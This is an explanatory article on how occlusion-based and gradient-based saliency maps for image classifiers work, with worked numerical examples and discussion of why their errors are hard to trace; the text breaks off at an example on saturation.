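# Saliency maps from occlusion and gradients: how they work and why their errors are hard to trace

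## What is a saliency map, and what question does it answer?

A saliency map, also called a heatmap, is a picture of which parts of an input matter for a neural network's output. The input is usually an image, and the map is then a second image of the same size, with bright or coloured spots on the pixels that supposedly mattered. If a network labels a photograph "husky", a good map would show whether the label depended on the dog's face, its fur or the snow behind it. Researchers make these maps because a trained network consists of millions of numbers, and hardly any of them means anything to a person on its own.

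### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is an array of numbers. Each pixel in a grey image has one number, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white, and each pixel in a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes this array and returns a number, called the class score or logit, for each possible class. The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest score.

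The classifiers in the early work on heatmaps for deep networks are convolutional networks, which compute the scores in a series of simple steps called layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. As Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 3 × 3 filter for a colour image has 27 weights, and the layer uses the same 27 everywhere, so a filter that detects a vertical edge can do so anywhere in the image. The next step is usually the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which turns each number z into max(0, z), so negative numbers become zero and positive ones stay the same. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Later layers apply their own filters to the results of earlier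 ones, and the features they compute after training are the network's learned representation.

A last step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the second score falls from 1 to 0, the first probability rises to about 79 per cent, although the first score has not changed. A map of what affects a probability therefore mixes evidence for the class with evidence against the other classes, which is a reason to make the map from the score.

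Training sets the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the derivative of the network's error with respect to each weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer towards the input. The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After training, backpropagation can also start from a class score instead of the error and continue back to the pixels. With the weights held fixed, this gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value in a single backward pass.

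### What goes into a heatmap

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) define a heatmap as a set of values h_p = H(x, f, p), one for each pixel p, where x is the image and f is the classifier. H is the attribution method, a procedure that scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. Changing the image, the classifier or the attribution method can therefore change the heatmap.

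Saliency maps also differ in how they display effects. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes maps in which red marks the pixels that raise the score and blue marks those that lower it. Other maps show the size of the effect but not its sign.

### Sensitivity and contribution

"Importance" is harder to define. Suppose a score is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10, so the score is 13. Raising a by 0.1 increases the score by 0.3, while raising b by 0.1 increases it by 0.1. The sensitivities are the derivatives, 3 and 1, so a ranks first by sensitivity.

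We can also ask how much of the 13 each input contributes. This requires a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. With a baseline of zero for both, removing a lowers the output by 3 points and removing b lowers it by 10. These drops are the inputs' contributions, so b ranks first.

Neither ranking is a mistake. Ancona and colleagues make the point with money: two investments grow into a total of 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Someone with a spare dollar should put it into the second. But if the first investment was $100,000 and the second $1,000, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first. Even the units differ, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes in an appendix: a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, a contribution just an amount of output. (Some authors,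 including those of that work, reserve the word "attribution" for contributions; in the wider usage it covers both.)

In a linear model, multiplying each input by its derivative gives exactly that input's contribution relative to a zero baseline, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out. In a deep network, the derivative depends on the input values, so the product may not equal how much the output would fall if that input were set to zero.

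The ranking can also depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition they propose a black image, which is a reasonable choice. But if the baseline in the example above is 0 and 9 instead of 0 and 0, the contributions become 3 and 1, and a ranks first again.

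For a photograph of a car, one can ask which changes to the pixels would make the image more or less of a car to the network, or which parts of the image as it stands are evidence for a car. Samek and colleagues hold that derivatives, strictly speaking, answer only the first question, while most people who look at a heatmap have the second in mind. The question also depends on which classes are being compared. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separate "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", since fur that distinguishes two breeds may be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. They find that the field still has no consensus on which question a saliency map should answer.

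### Explaining one decision at a time

Researchers proposed explaining classifiers by their derivatives before deep networks made the idea popular. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues described it in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, journal version 2010). They wrote that most earlier methods gave only an "ensemble view", which ranked the inputs by their usefulness across a whole dataset. Of the usual classifiers, only decision trees explained individual decisions.

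For a classifier with two classes, they proposed computing the gradient of one class's predicted probability at the case in question. The gradient lists the derivatives of that probability with respect to every input. A large entry marks an influential input, and its sign shows whether increasing that input raises or lowers the probability. When a classifier produced no probabilities, they fitted a second, smooth classifier to imitate it and differentiated that one.

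They tried this on 16 × 16 images of handwritten twos and eights. For some of the twos, drawing the gradient as an image showed the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an eight. This image is a sensitivity map, though it wasn't called one, and it can be read as instructions for editing the original.

In their larger test, they trained a model on part of a set of 6,512 compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, and described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful, nine had positive gradients, and all five known to be protective had negative ones. Looking at compounds individually also revealed an exception that a ranking over the whole dataset would have hidden. Epoxides, a group that usually makes a molecule mutagenic, had gradients just below zero in nearly all the steroids that contained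 them. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids.

The tenth harmful substructure, aromatic nitrosamine, appeared mostly irrelevant in the explanations. Baehrens and colleagues checked the data and found that very few compounds contained it, with too few in the training set for the model to learn the pattern. On their account, the odd explanation accurately reflected a gap in the model.

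They also acknowledged a weakness in their own method. The gradient is zero where the probability is at its maximum, for instance in the middle of a cluster of similar cases, even if one input clearly determines the class. Second derivatives can help at such a point, but they are also zero where the probability is flat over a whole region.

The other approach, leaving something out and seeing how the prediction changes, was also already in use by then. Baehrens and colleagues cite 2008 work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who compared a model's prediction for a single case with and without a given feature. A trained model needs a value for every feature, so leaving one out meant either retraining the model without it or filling in a neutral value. Methods that hide parts of an image face the same problem.

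### Why interest rose after 2012

This remained a specialist concern for some years, until ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8 per cent. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the only deep network in the 2012 contest won with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten points better than the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built it, describe a network of this type in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has five convolutional layers, two further layers, a softmax over the 1,000 classes and 60 million parameters. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, calls 2012 a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries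 in 2013 used deep convolutional networks.

So the best image classifiers suddenly had features that nobody had designed or could readily describe. Two kinds of heatmap for these classifiers appeared in 2013. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the image with a grey square and recorded how the output changed, which comes closer to measuring contribution. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels, which measures sensitivity.

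### What people wanted from the maps

One hope for saliency maps was that they would show whether a network gets the right answer for the right reason, which accuracy alone cannot show. In a small demonstration, Birchfield trained a network to tell cats from cars after putting a white square in the corner of every car picture in the training set and none of the cat pictures. The network scored 98 per cent on test images prepared in the same way, but 63 per cent once the squares were removed. It had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A saliency map that highlighted the corner would have revealed the problem to someone who had seen only the 98 per cent score.

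Sundararajan and colleagues list further uses. Developers could debug a network or extract rules from it, and doctors could see which part of a medical scan led to a network's recommendation, which would help them judge when to overrule it. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, writes that heatmaps already routinely accompany mammography classifiers, and that people take a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that the classifier relied on the cancer.

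All of these uses require the map to be faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what the model uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A map is plausible if it matches what a person expects. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. They write about language processing, but the distinction also applies to images. In their worst case, a judge relies on a convincing but false explanation of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend.

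Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Testing whether users make better decisions with the maps does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Ancona and colleagues warn that, in practice, people favour methods whose maps fit their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely.

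Researchers therefore have to infer faithfulness from indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem. The problem is worst when a map looks strange. Suppose the map for the husky highlights the snow. The network may have learned to recognise huskies by snow, in which case the map is faithful and has exposed a bad classifier. But the same map could appear if the network relies on the dog and the attribution method has put the importance in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate a faulty model from a faulty method, and Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, call this inability to identify the "source of error" a central obstacle to designing attribution methods. Baehrens and colleagues could explain their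 odd result by counting the compounds that contained an aromatic nitrosamine. Pixels aren't labelled as parts that can be counted this way, so telling a fault in the method from a fault in the network takes experiments designed for that purpose.

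## How does an occlusion map work, and when does it mislead?

An occlusion map records how a network's output changes as each part of an image is covered in turn. In a photo of a husky in snow, if covering the dog's face sharply lowers the score for "husky" and covering the snow barely changes it, the map is bright on the face and dark on the snow. The method needs no access to the network's weights or derivatives, so it works on any classifier that takes an image and returns scores.

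### The algorithm and its cost

1. Run the network on the original image and note the score of the class in question.
2. Choose the size of a square patch, a fill for it (often grey or black) and a stride, the number of pixels the patch moves each time.
3. Overwrite the pixels in the top left corner with the patch and run the network again.
4. Subtract the new score from the original score.
5. Restore the pixels, move the patch by one stride and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
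6. Draw the differences as an image.

An occlusion map assigns patch p the value f(x) − f(x_p), where f is the class score, x is the image and x_p is the image with patch p replaced by the fill. Suppose the score for "car" is 12. If hiding a wheel lowers it to 7, the wheel's patch gets 5. If hiding a tree raises it to 13, the tree's patch gets −1, meaning the tree lowered the score. Each value measures how much a patch contributes to the score compared with the fill that replaces it.

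When patches overlap, each pixel gets several differences, and a common approach is to average them. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), for instance, moves a 5 × 5 window one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average difference over all the windows that contain it. A pixel that the network ignores can therefore get a high score if the network relies on its neighbours.

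Recording the probability instead of the score changes what the map shows. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used a refined form of occlusion on a photograph for which the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three score maps looked alike, since the same features identify any elephant, but the probability maps differed and showed that the network used the ears to tell the three kinds apart.

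The main drawback of an occlusion map is the number of times the network has to run. On a 224 × 224 image, a 32-pixel patch with a stride of 8 has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction, so the map takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, plus one for the original image. With a stride of 1, it takes 37,249, plus the original. MathWorks' tutorial *Network Visualization Based on Occlusion Sensitivity* centres a patch on every pixel, so it needs 50,176 altered copies of a single photograph. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass.

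### Zeiler and Fergus's three photographs

When a network labels a photograph correctly, it may have recognised the object or only its usual surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to find out which. They trained an eight-layer network, similar to the one that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, on 1.3 million photographs. Then they moved a grey square across three test images. At each position, they recorded the most probable class and the probability of the correct class.

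They also tracked the feature map (the grid of outputs from a single filter) in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. To see what it responded to, they used the deconvnet, another technique from the same paper.

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature responded to the dog's face. The network's top prediction was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible. In a picture labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature responded to text on the car, yet the classifier depended most on the wheel. In the last picture, which was labelled "Afghan hound" but also contained people, the strongest feature responded to the human faces, but the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the dog. For some positions the top prediction was another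 breed, and for others it was "mortarboard" or "ice lolly".

The car and hound examples show that the most active feature can be a poor guide to the decision, because a class score combines many feature maps and the most active one may have little to do with the class. Someone who looked only at the fifth layer would have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the hound's owners to recognise it.

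Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects within the scene. In the conference version of their paper, they describe the network as "highly sensitive to local structure in the image" and not just reliant on broad context. The drops in probability support the claim about local structure, at least for three chosen photographs, but they are weaker evidence about context. A small square hides only a little of the background at a time, so if a lawn helps the network to recognise dogs, the grass that remains visible may be enough. Zeiler and Fergus also don't give the square's size or stride, which both affect what the map can detect.

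In another test in the 2013 preprint, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared how the network's features changed. In the fifth layer, hiding an eye or the nose changed the features more consistently across the dogs than hiding random parts did, with inconsistency scores of 0.067 to 0.079 for the facial parts and 0.107 for the random ones. By the seventh layer, the difference had nearly disappeared. So researchers can also use occlusion to study the learned representation by recording the features instead of the class score.

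### Backups and partners

The lawn is an example of a general weakness, which two small functions can show exactly. Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of its two inputs, where a = b = 1 and hidden inputs are replaced with 0. The output is 1. Hiding a gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change and a scores 0. The same is true of b. The map is therefore blank, even though hiding both inputs would lower the output from 1 to 0.

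Now let the output be min(a, b), the smaller of the two. Hiding either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

| Output at a = b = 1 | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Drop when both are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A network can compute both functions exactly using ReLU: max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). In a photograph, the maximum arises when either of two dogs would be enough for the label "dog", and the minimum arises when both wheels must be visible for the label "bicycle".

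Each number in the table correctly measures the effect of hiding one input alone. The error comes from treating the numbers as shares of the output, or a zero as proof that the network doesn't use an input. A patch big enough to cover both inputs would reveal the backup, but if the two dogs stand at opposite edges of the picture, that patch would also hide nearly everything else.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

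The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, handles both cases. To compute it for an image, we start with everything hidden and reveal the parts one by one, in every possible order. A part's value is the average change in the output when that part is revealed. With max(a, b), input a adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is ½. With min(a, b), it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is again ½. In both cases, the values of a and b add up to 1, the total change in the output.

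*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey and taxonomy of attribution methods, correctly describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses a single combination of features. Occlusion considers only the case in which the part is added last, with everything else already visible. The survey is also correct that occlusion lacks completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. The table above shows sums both larger and smaller than this difference.

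They also wrongly claim that occlusion is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value when the features inside the patch are statistically independent of those outside. Suppose a and b are independent coin flips that both came up 1. For max(a, b), occlusion still gives 0 and the Shapley value is still ½. If we average over the possible values of a hidden flip instead of filling in 0, the Shapley value becomes ⅛ but occlusion stays at 0. The gap comes from how the function combines its inputs, so independence in the data doesn't remove it. The two measures agree if the output is a sum of one part that depends only on the patch and another that depends only on the rest.

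Computing exact Shapley values for images is infeasible. Even a coarse 7 × 7 grid has 49 cells, which can be hidden in 2^49 combinations, or over 560 trillion. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the cells. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) lists this approach among the prominent methods related to occlusion. Each order still takes about 49 forward passes, and most of the images run through the model have large parts missing.

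### The patch is also something to see

Patch size matters even when no feature has a backup elsewhere in the image. Zintgraf and colleagues varied it in their refined version and found, to their surprise, that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect. But the positive and negative scores in that map were hard to interpret. Patches of 10 × 10 pixels gave a smoother, more readable map, and very large patches gave a blurry one. The large-patch maps weren't just averages of the small-patch ones, because pixels that do little alone can matter together.

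The fill causes a deeper problem. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces 26 explanation methods to the same idea of removing part of the input, and connects it with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one respect. Covering a dog's face in a photograph with a grey square changes two things, because it removes the face and adds a square with four sharp edges.

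The grey square used to hide part of an image can itself act as evidence for a label. In the MathWorks tutorial, a network correctly labels a photograph of a man playing a French horn, but changes the label to "notebook" when a 71 × 71 grey patch covers part of the picture. The author jokingly suggests that the patch looks like a notebook to the network. A patch over the man's head leaves the label unchanged, and the full map plausibly marks the horn's valves and slides as important. But the new label alone doesn't show how much of the change came from hiding the valves and how much came from adding a grey square. Comparing the class scores before and after would help. If the score for "notebook" rose sharply while the score for "French horn" hardly fell, the patch was adding evidence for "notebook".

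An image with a pasted square is unlike anything in the training data, so training didn't determine how the network should respond to it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting systematic distortion "missingness bias". One can measure it by comparing how often the network predicts each class on ordinary images and on images with random parts removed. A shift towards particular classes means that the fill isn't neutral.

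There may be no neutral way to fill the masked region. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) tested three fills on three sound classifiers with 1,100 recordings. Even when the whole recording was masked, leaving none of its information, each fill produced a distinctive pattern of class scores. The experiment concerns sound, but an image classifier also has to return scores for a plain grey image.

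Blurring a region avoids the sharp edges but hides less. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) kept a selected set of pixels from a photograph of a spaniel and replaced the rest with either grey or a blurred copy of the photograph. The probability of the correct class was 0.34 with the grey fill and 0.93 with the blurred one. For a coucal, a kind of bird, the probabilities were 0.26 and 1.00. The blurred surroundings still contained the rough colours and layout of the scene, and the network used them.

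A fixed fill also misses regions that already have its colour. Covering such a region changes nothing, so its score is zero however much the network relies on it. For example, a grey patch cannot show that a network recognises roads by plain grey asphalt.

### Plausible fills

One fix is to replace the patch with plausible pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues started from the 2008 method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which averages the prediction over the values the missing feature takes across the dataset. This is crude for pixels, because a pixel usually resembles its neighbours. So for each 10 × 10 window, they used the 14 × 14 region around it to draw ten possible fills from a multivariate normal distribution, which models how neighbouring pixels vary together. They then averaged the ten predictions and compared the result with the original prediction.

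The comparison uses odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1, and the window's score is log₂ 9 − log₂ 1, or about 3.2. Each pixel's score is the average score of the windows that contain it.

In the ostrich and saxophone examples, these maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with fills from other photographs. That makes them more plausible, but it doesn't establish that they are more faithful. The maps were also slow to compute. A 224 × 224 image has 46,225 positions for a 10 × 10 window, so ten fills at each position require more than 460,000 forward passes. One image took 20 to 70 minutes on a graphics processor, depending on the network.

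Plausible fills also change what the map measures. As Zintgraf and colleagues explain, a pixel now scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from the pixels around it. Suppose a network's output is the value of input a, and another input, b, always equals a. If we hide a and fill the gap with a plausible value based on b, the fill restores a and the output stays the same. Input a then scores 0 even though it is the only input the network uses, whereas a black fill would have correctly shown that the network depends on it.

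Researchers disagree about which kind of fill is correct. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove a feature while respecting the axioms of probability is to average over its plausible values, given everything still visible. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum take the opposite view and recommend overwriting the feature regardless of the others in almost all cases, because filling in plausible values confuses association with causation. The example with a and b favours overwriting if the goal is to find out what the network uses, but overwriting also produces the off-distribution images.

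Image generators now make much more realistic fills than a normal distribution can. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue, which comes close to the comparison a doctor would want. It is less clear whether realism gives better maps. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared realistic fills with LIME, a method that hides random groups of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The realistic fills did better on a measure that rewards small highlighted areas that the classifier can still recognise when they are cropped from the image. An earlier version of LIME with generated fills had only matched the original on this measure.

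### Searching for the smallest mask

Occlusion misses backups because it hides one patch at a time. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead search for the smallest set of pixels whose removal destroys the prediction. Their mask m assigns each pixel a number from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete), and deletion usually means a strong blur. They choose the mask that minimises

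λ × (sum of 1 − m over all pixels) + f(x masked by m),

where f is here the probability of the class. The first term is a charge for deleting pixels, λ sets the price, and the second term rewards a low probability. (Sarpong and Commey's version of this formula puts the charge on the pixels that remain, so under their own definition of a mask the best solution would be to delete the whole image.)

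With max(a, b) and a small λ, the best mask deletes both inputs, so it no longer misses the backup. With min(a, b), deleting one input is enough, and deleting the other would only increase the penalty. The mask then marks either a or b, and the network doesn't determine which. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the reverse search, for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction. In that search, one input is enough to preserve the maximum, but preserving the minimum requires both.

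The search takes about 300 steps, fewer than the 625 passes of the sliding patch, but each step also needs a gradient, which requires access to the network's internals. An unrestricted search tends to exploit quirks of the network. One mask drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp artefacts to the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse 28 × 28 mask, enlarged and smoothed it, penalised abrupt changes and shifted it randomly by a few pixels during the search. The smooth masks worked less well on very small objects.

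For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask picked out a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi covered each by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar did. They then looked through some of the training pictures for that class, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars. The model had apparently learned to use spoons as a shortcut, but it took these two checks as well as the map to support that explanation.

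The more elaborate optimised masks don't always beat ordinary occlusion. On about 20,000 photographs, the brightest point of the map fell on the right object 44.5 per cent of the time for occlusion and 37.5 per cent for the masks. When the task was to draw a box around the object, the masks had the lower error, about 43 to 44 per cent against 49 to 51 for occlusion. Both tests measure agreement with human labels, and Fong and Vedaldi hadn't expected masks optimised to find a minimal part to do especially well on them.

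### Averaging over random masks

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many parts of the image at once and needs no gradients. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible. *RISE* then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it at random and darkens the hidden areas to black. A pixel's score is the average probability of the class over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

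For max(a, b), the output is 1 whenever a or b is visible, so both score 1. For min(a, b), the output is 1 in half of the masks that show a, and likewise for b, so both score ½. Random masks can therefore detect inputs that can substitute for each other. However, the scores don't measure contributions, because an input c that the network ignores would still score the average output over all masks, which is ¾ for max and ¼ for min. Only the differences between pixels' scores are informative, and the background can appear bright on the map even if the network didn't use it.

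In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network found both sheep and a cow in a photograph that contained only sheep. The maps highlighted the white animals for "sheep" and a black one for "cow", and the researchers suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. Their method did better than a sliding patch on their own tests, which grade a map by deleting or inserting the pixels it highlights.

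It took 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, while the sliding patch in their comparison, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, needs only 441 positions. On average half of each image is black, so the fill problem remains. The maps also contain sampling noise, which Petsiuk and colleagues noticed especially in pictures with objects of different sizes. A finer grid makes this worse. Sakowicz (2022) reports in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side settle quickly but give coarse maps, while those with more than 12 stay noisy without more than 10,000 masks. With small cells, a random mask is also less likely to hide or show a whole feature, such as a face.

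## How does a gradient map work, and what does it miss?

A gradient map shows how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. It takes much less computation than an occlusion map, and it does not alter the image, so there is no patch size or fill to choose. However, the derivatives only describe how the network responds to very small changes in the image.

### From a linear score to a map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, where importance is easy to read off. Its score for a class is

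S(I) = w · I + b,

where I is the image written as one long list of pixel values, w holds a weight for each value and b is a constant. Raising a pixel value by 1 changes the score by that pixel's weight, so large weights, positive or negative, belong to important pixels.

A deep network has no such list of weights, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But close to a particular image I₀, a straight-line approximation works well. The first-order Taylor expansion provides it:

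S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w is the derivative of S with respect to I at I₀.

The derivatives now play the part of the weights, except that every image has its own.

A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value. If the derivatives are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4, the pixel gets 0.9. This discards the derivative's sign and which colour it belongs to. It can also overstate the effect of a change in brightness. In this example, raising all three colour values by the same small amount lowers the score by only 0.3 times that amount, because the derivatives partly cancel out. For the maps in their paper, they also averaged the results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

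They describe the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, which follows from the mathematics. They also expect these pixels to lie on the object, but that is an assumption about how trained networks behave.

### The backward pass, by hand

One could estimate the derivative for each pixel value by changing that value slightly and running the network again, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so this would take 150,528 extra forward passes. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass. It works back through the network, using the derivatives for each layer's outputs to compute those for the layer's inputs, so it doesn't have to repeat the calculation for each pixel. A map for a different class takes another backward pass.

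In the backward pass, a ReLU multiplies the derivative by 1 if the unit's input was positive and by 0 otherwise (Fleuret, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, lecture slides). A unit that was off in the forward pass therefore blocks the derivative.

Take the network

S = 5 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂),

which has a "difference unit" and a "sum unit". At (1, 2), the difference unit receives −1 and outputs 0, while the sum unit receives 4 and outputs 4, so S = 4. In the backward pass, the difference unit blocks its factor of 5. The sum unit passes on its factor of 1, which its weights turn into 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The gradient is (2, 1).

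At (2.5, 2), the difference unit receives 0.5 and switches on, so S = 2.5 + 7 = 9.5. The unit now adds 5 to the derivative for x₁ and subtracts 5 from the derivative for x₂, which makes the gradient (7, −4).

| | At (1, 2) | At (2.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 9.5 |
| Derivative for x₁ | 2 | 7 |
| Derivative for x₂ | 1 | −4 |
| Drop in score if x₁ is set to 0 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Drop in score if x₂ is set to 0 | −3 | −8 |

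For positive inputs, this network consists of two linear pieces that meet where x₁ = x₂. S equals 2x₁ + x₂ when x₁ < x₂, and 7x₁ − 4x₂ when x₁ > x₂. The gradient describes only the piece on which the input lies. If we start at (1, 2) and raise x₁, the linear approximation is exact until x₁ reaches 2. At x₁ = 2.5, the approximation gives a score of 7, but the true score is 9.5.

The derivative for x₂ changes sign between the two points, so a small increase in x₂ raises the score at (1, 2) but lowers it at (2.5, 2). A map of absolute values shows 1 and 4, which hides the sign change and makes x₂ seem only more important at the second point.

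The last row of the table shows how far sensitivity and contribution can diverge. At (1, 2), raising x₂ slightly increases the score, but so does removing x₂, because the difference unit then switches on. Both results are correct because the changes differ in size, and only removing x₂ moves the input far enough to reach the other linear piece.

The gradient also jumps at the boundary. With x₂ fixed at 2, moving x₁ from 1.99 to 2.01 raises the score only from 5.98 to 6.07, but the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (7, −4). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show the same jump in a single ReLU and consider it a defect, because an importance score shouldn't jump when the input and output barely change. Samek and colleagues expect the on-off rule to make gradient maps pick up mostly local details, such as what would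 make a given car look slightly more like a car, and few of the features that make up the whole car. Large networks have many ReLUs, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that their raw gradient maps are visibly noisy.

### Why the score and not the probability?

Simonyan and colleagues explain this choice in connection with another technique from the same paper, which generates an image to represent a whole class. They start from a blank image, keep the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjust the pixels to maximise

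S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where the second term is a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting pictures show several aspects of the class at once.

They maximised the class's score rather than its probability because the probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the results were less visually distinct.

The same difference affects saliency maps. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p₁ is

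p₁(1 − p₁) × (gradient of S₁ − gradient of S₂).

The gradient therefore depends on both scores. It also shrinks when the network is confident. At p₁ = 0.99, the factor in front is about 0.01. This factor dims all pixels equally, so it has no effect once the map is rescaled for display, but subtracting the other class's gradient can change which pixels stand out.

Using the score also has a drawback, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function of the image to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the gradient. Suppose two classes have the scores 2x₁ and x₁. The gradient for the first class is (2, 0), so only x₁ shows up in the map. If we add 10x₂ to both scores, the probabilities stay the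 same, but the gradient becomes (2, 10) and x₂ dominates the map.

The new map correctly shows the sensitivity of the score, but the score now contains something irrelevant to the classification. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could in principle produce such a pair of networks, with identical outputs but very different score gradients.

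Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why score maps from ordinary networks look meaningful if they could be arbitrary. They suggest that the scores implicitly model what images of each class look like, and that the maps reflect this model. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that brings the implicit model closer to the real images. The maps became more structured and more informative, though accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent in the main version. Pushing the implicit model away from the data had the opposite effect on the maps. If they are right, a score map can look sensible because the network has captured the appearance of huskies, even where that appearance doesn't help to tell huskies from other dogs.

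Neither choice is always better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient methods varied considerably depending on whether they used scores or probabilities, although using scores gave better localisation.

### Saturation

As Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged, a feature can be decisive and still have a derivative of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with one input and one ReLU:

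f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

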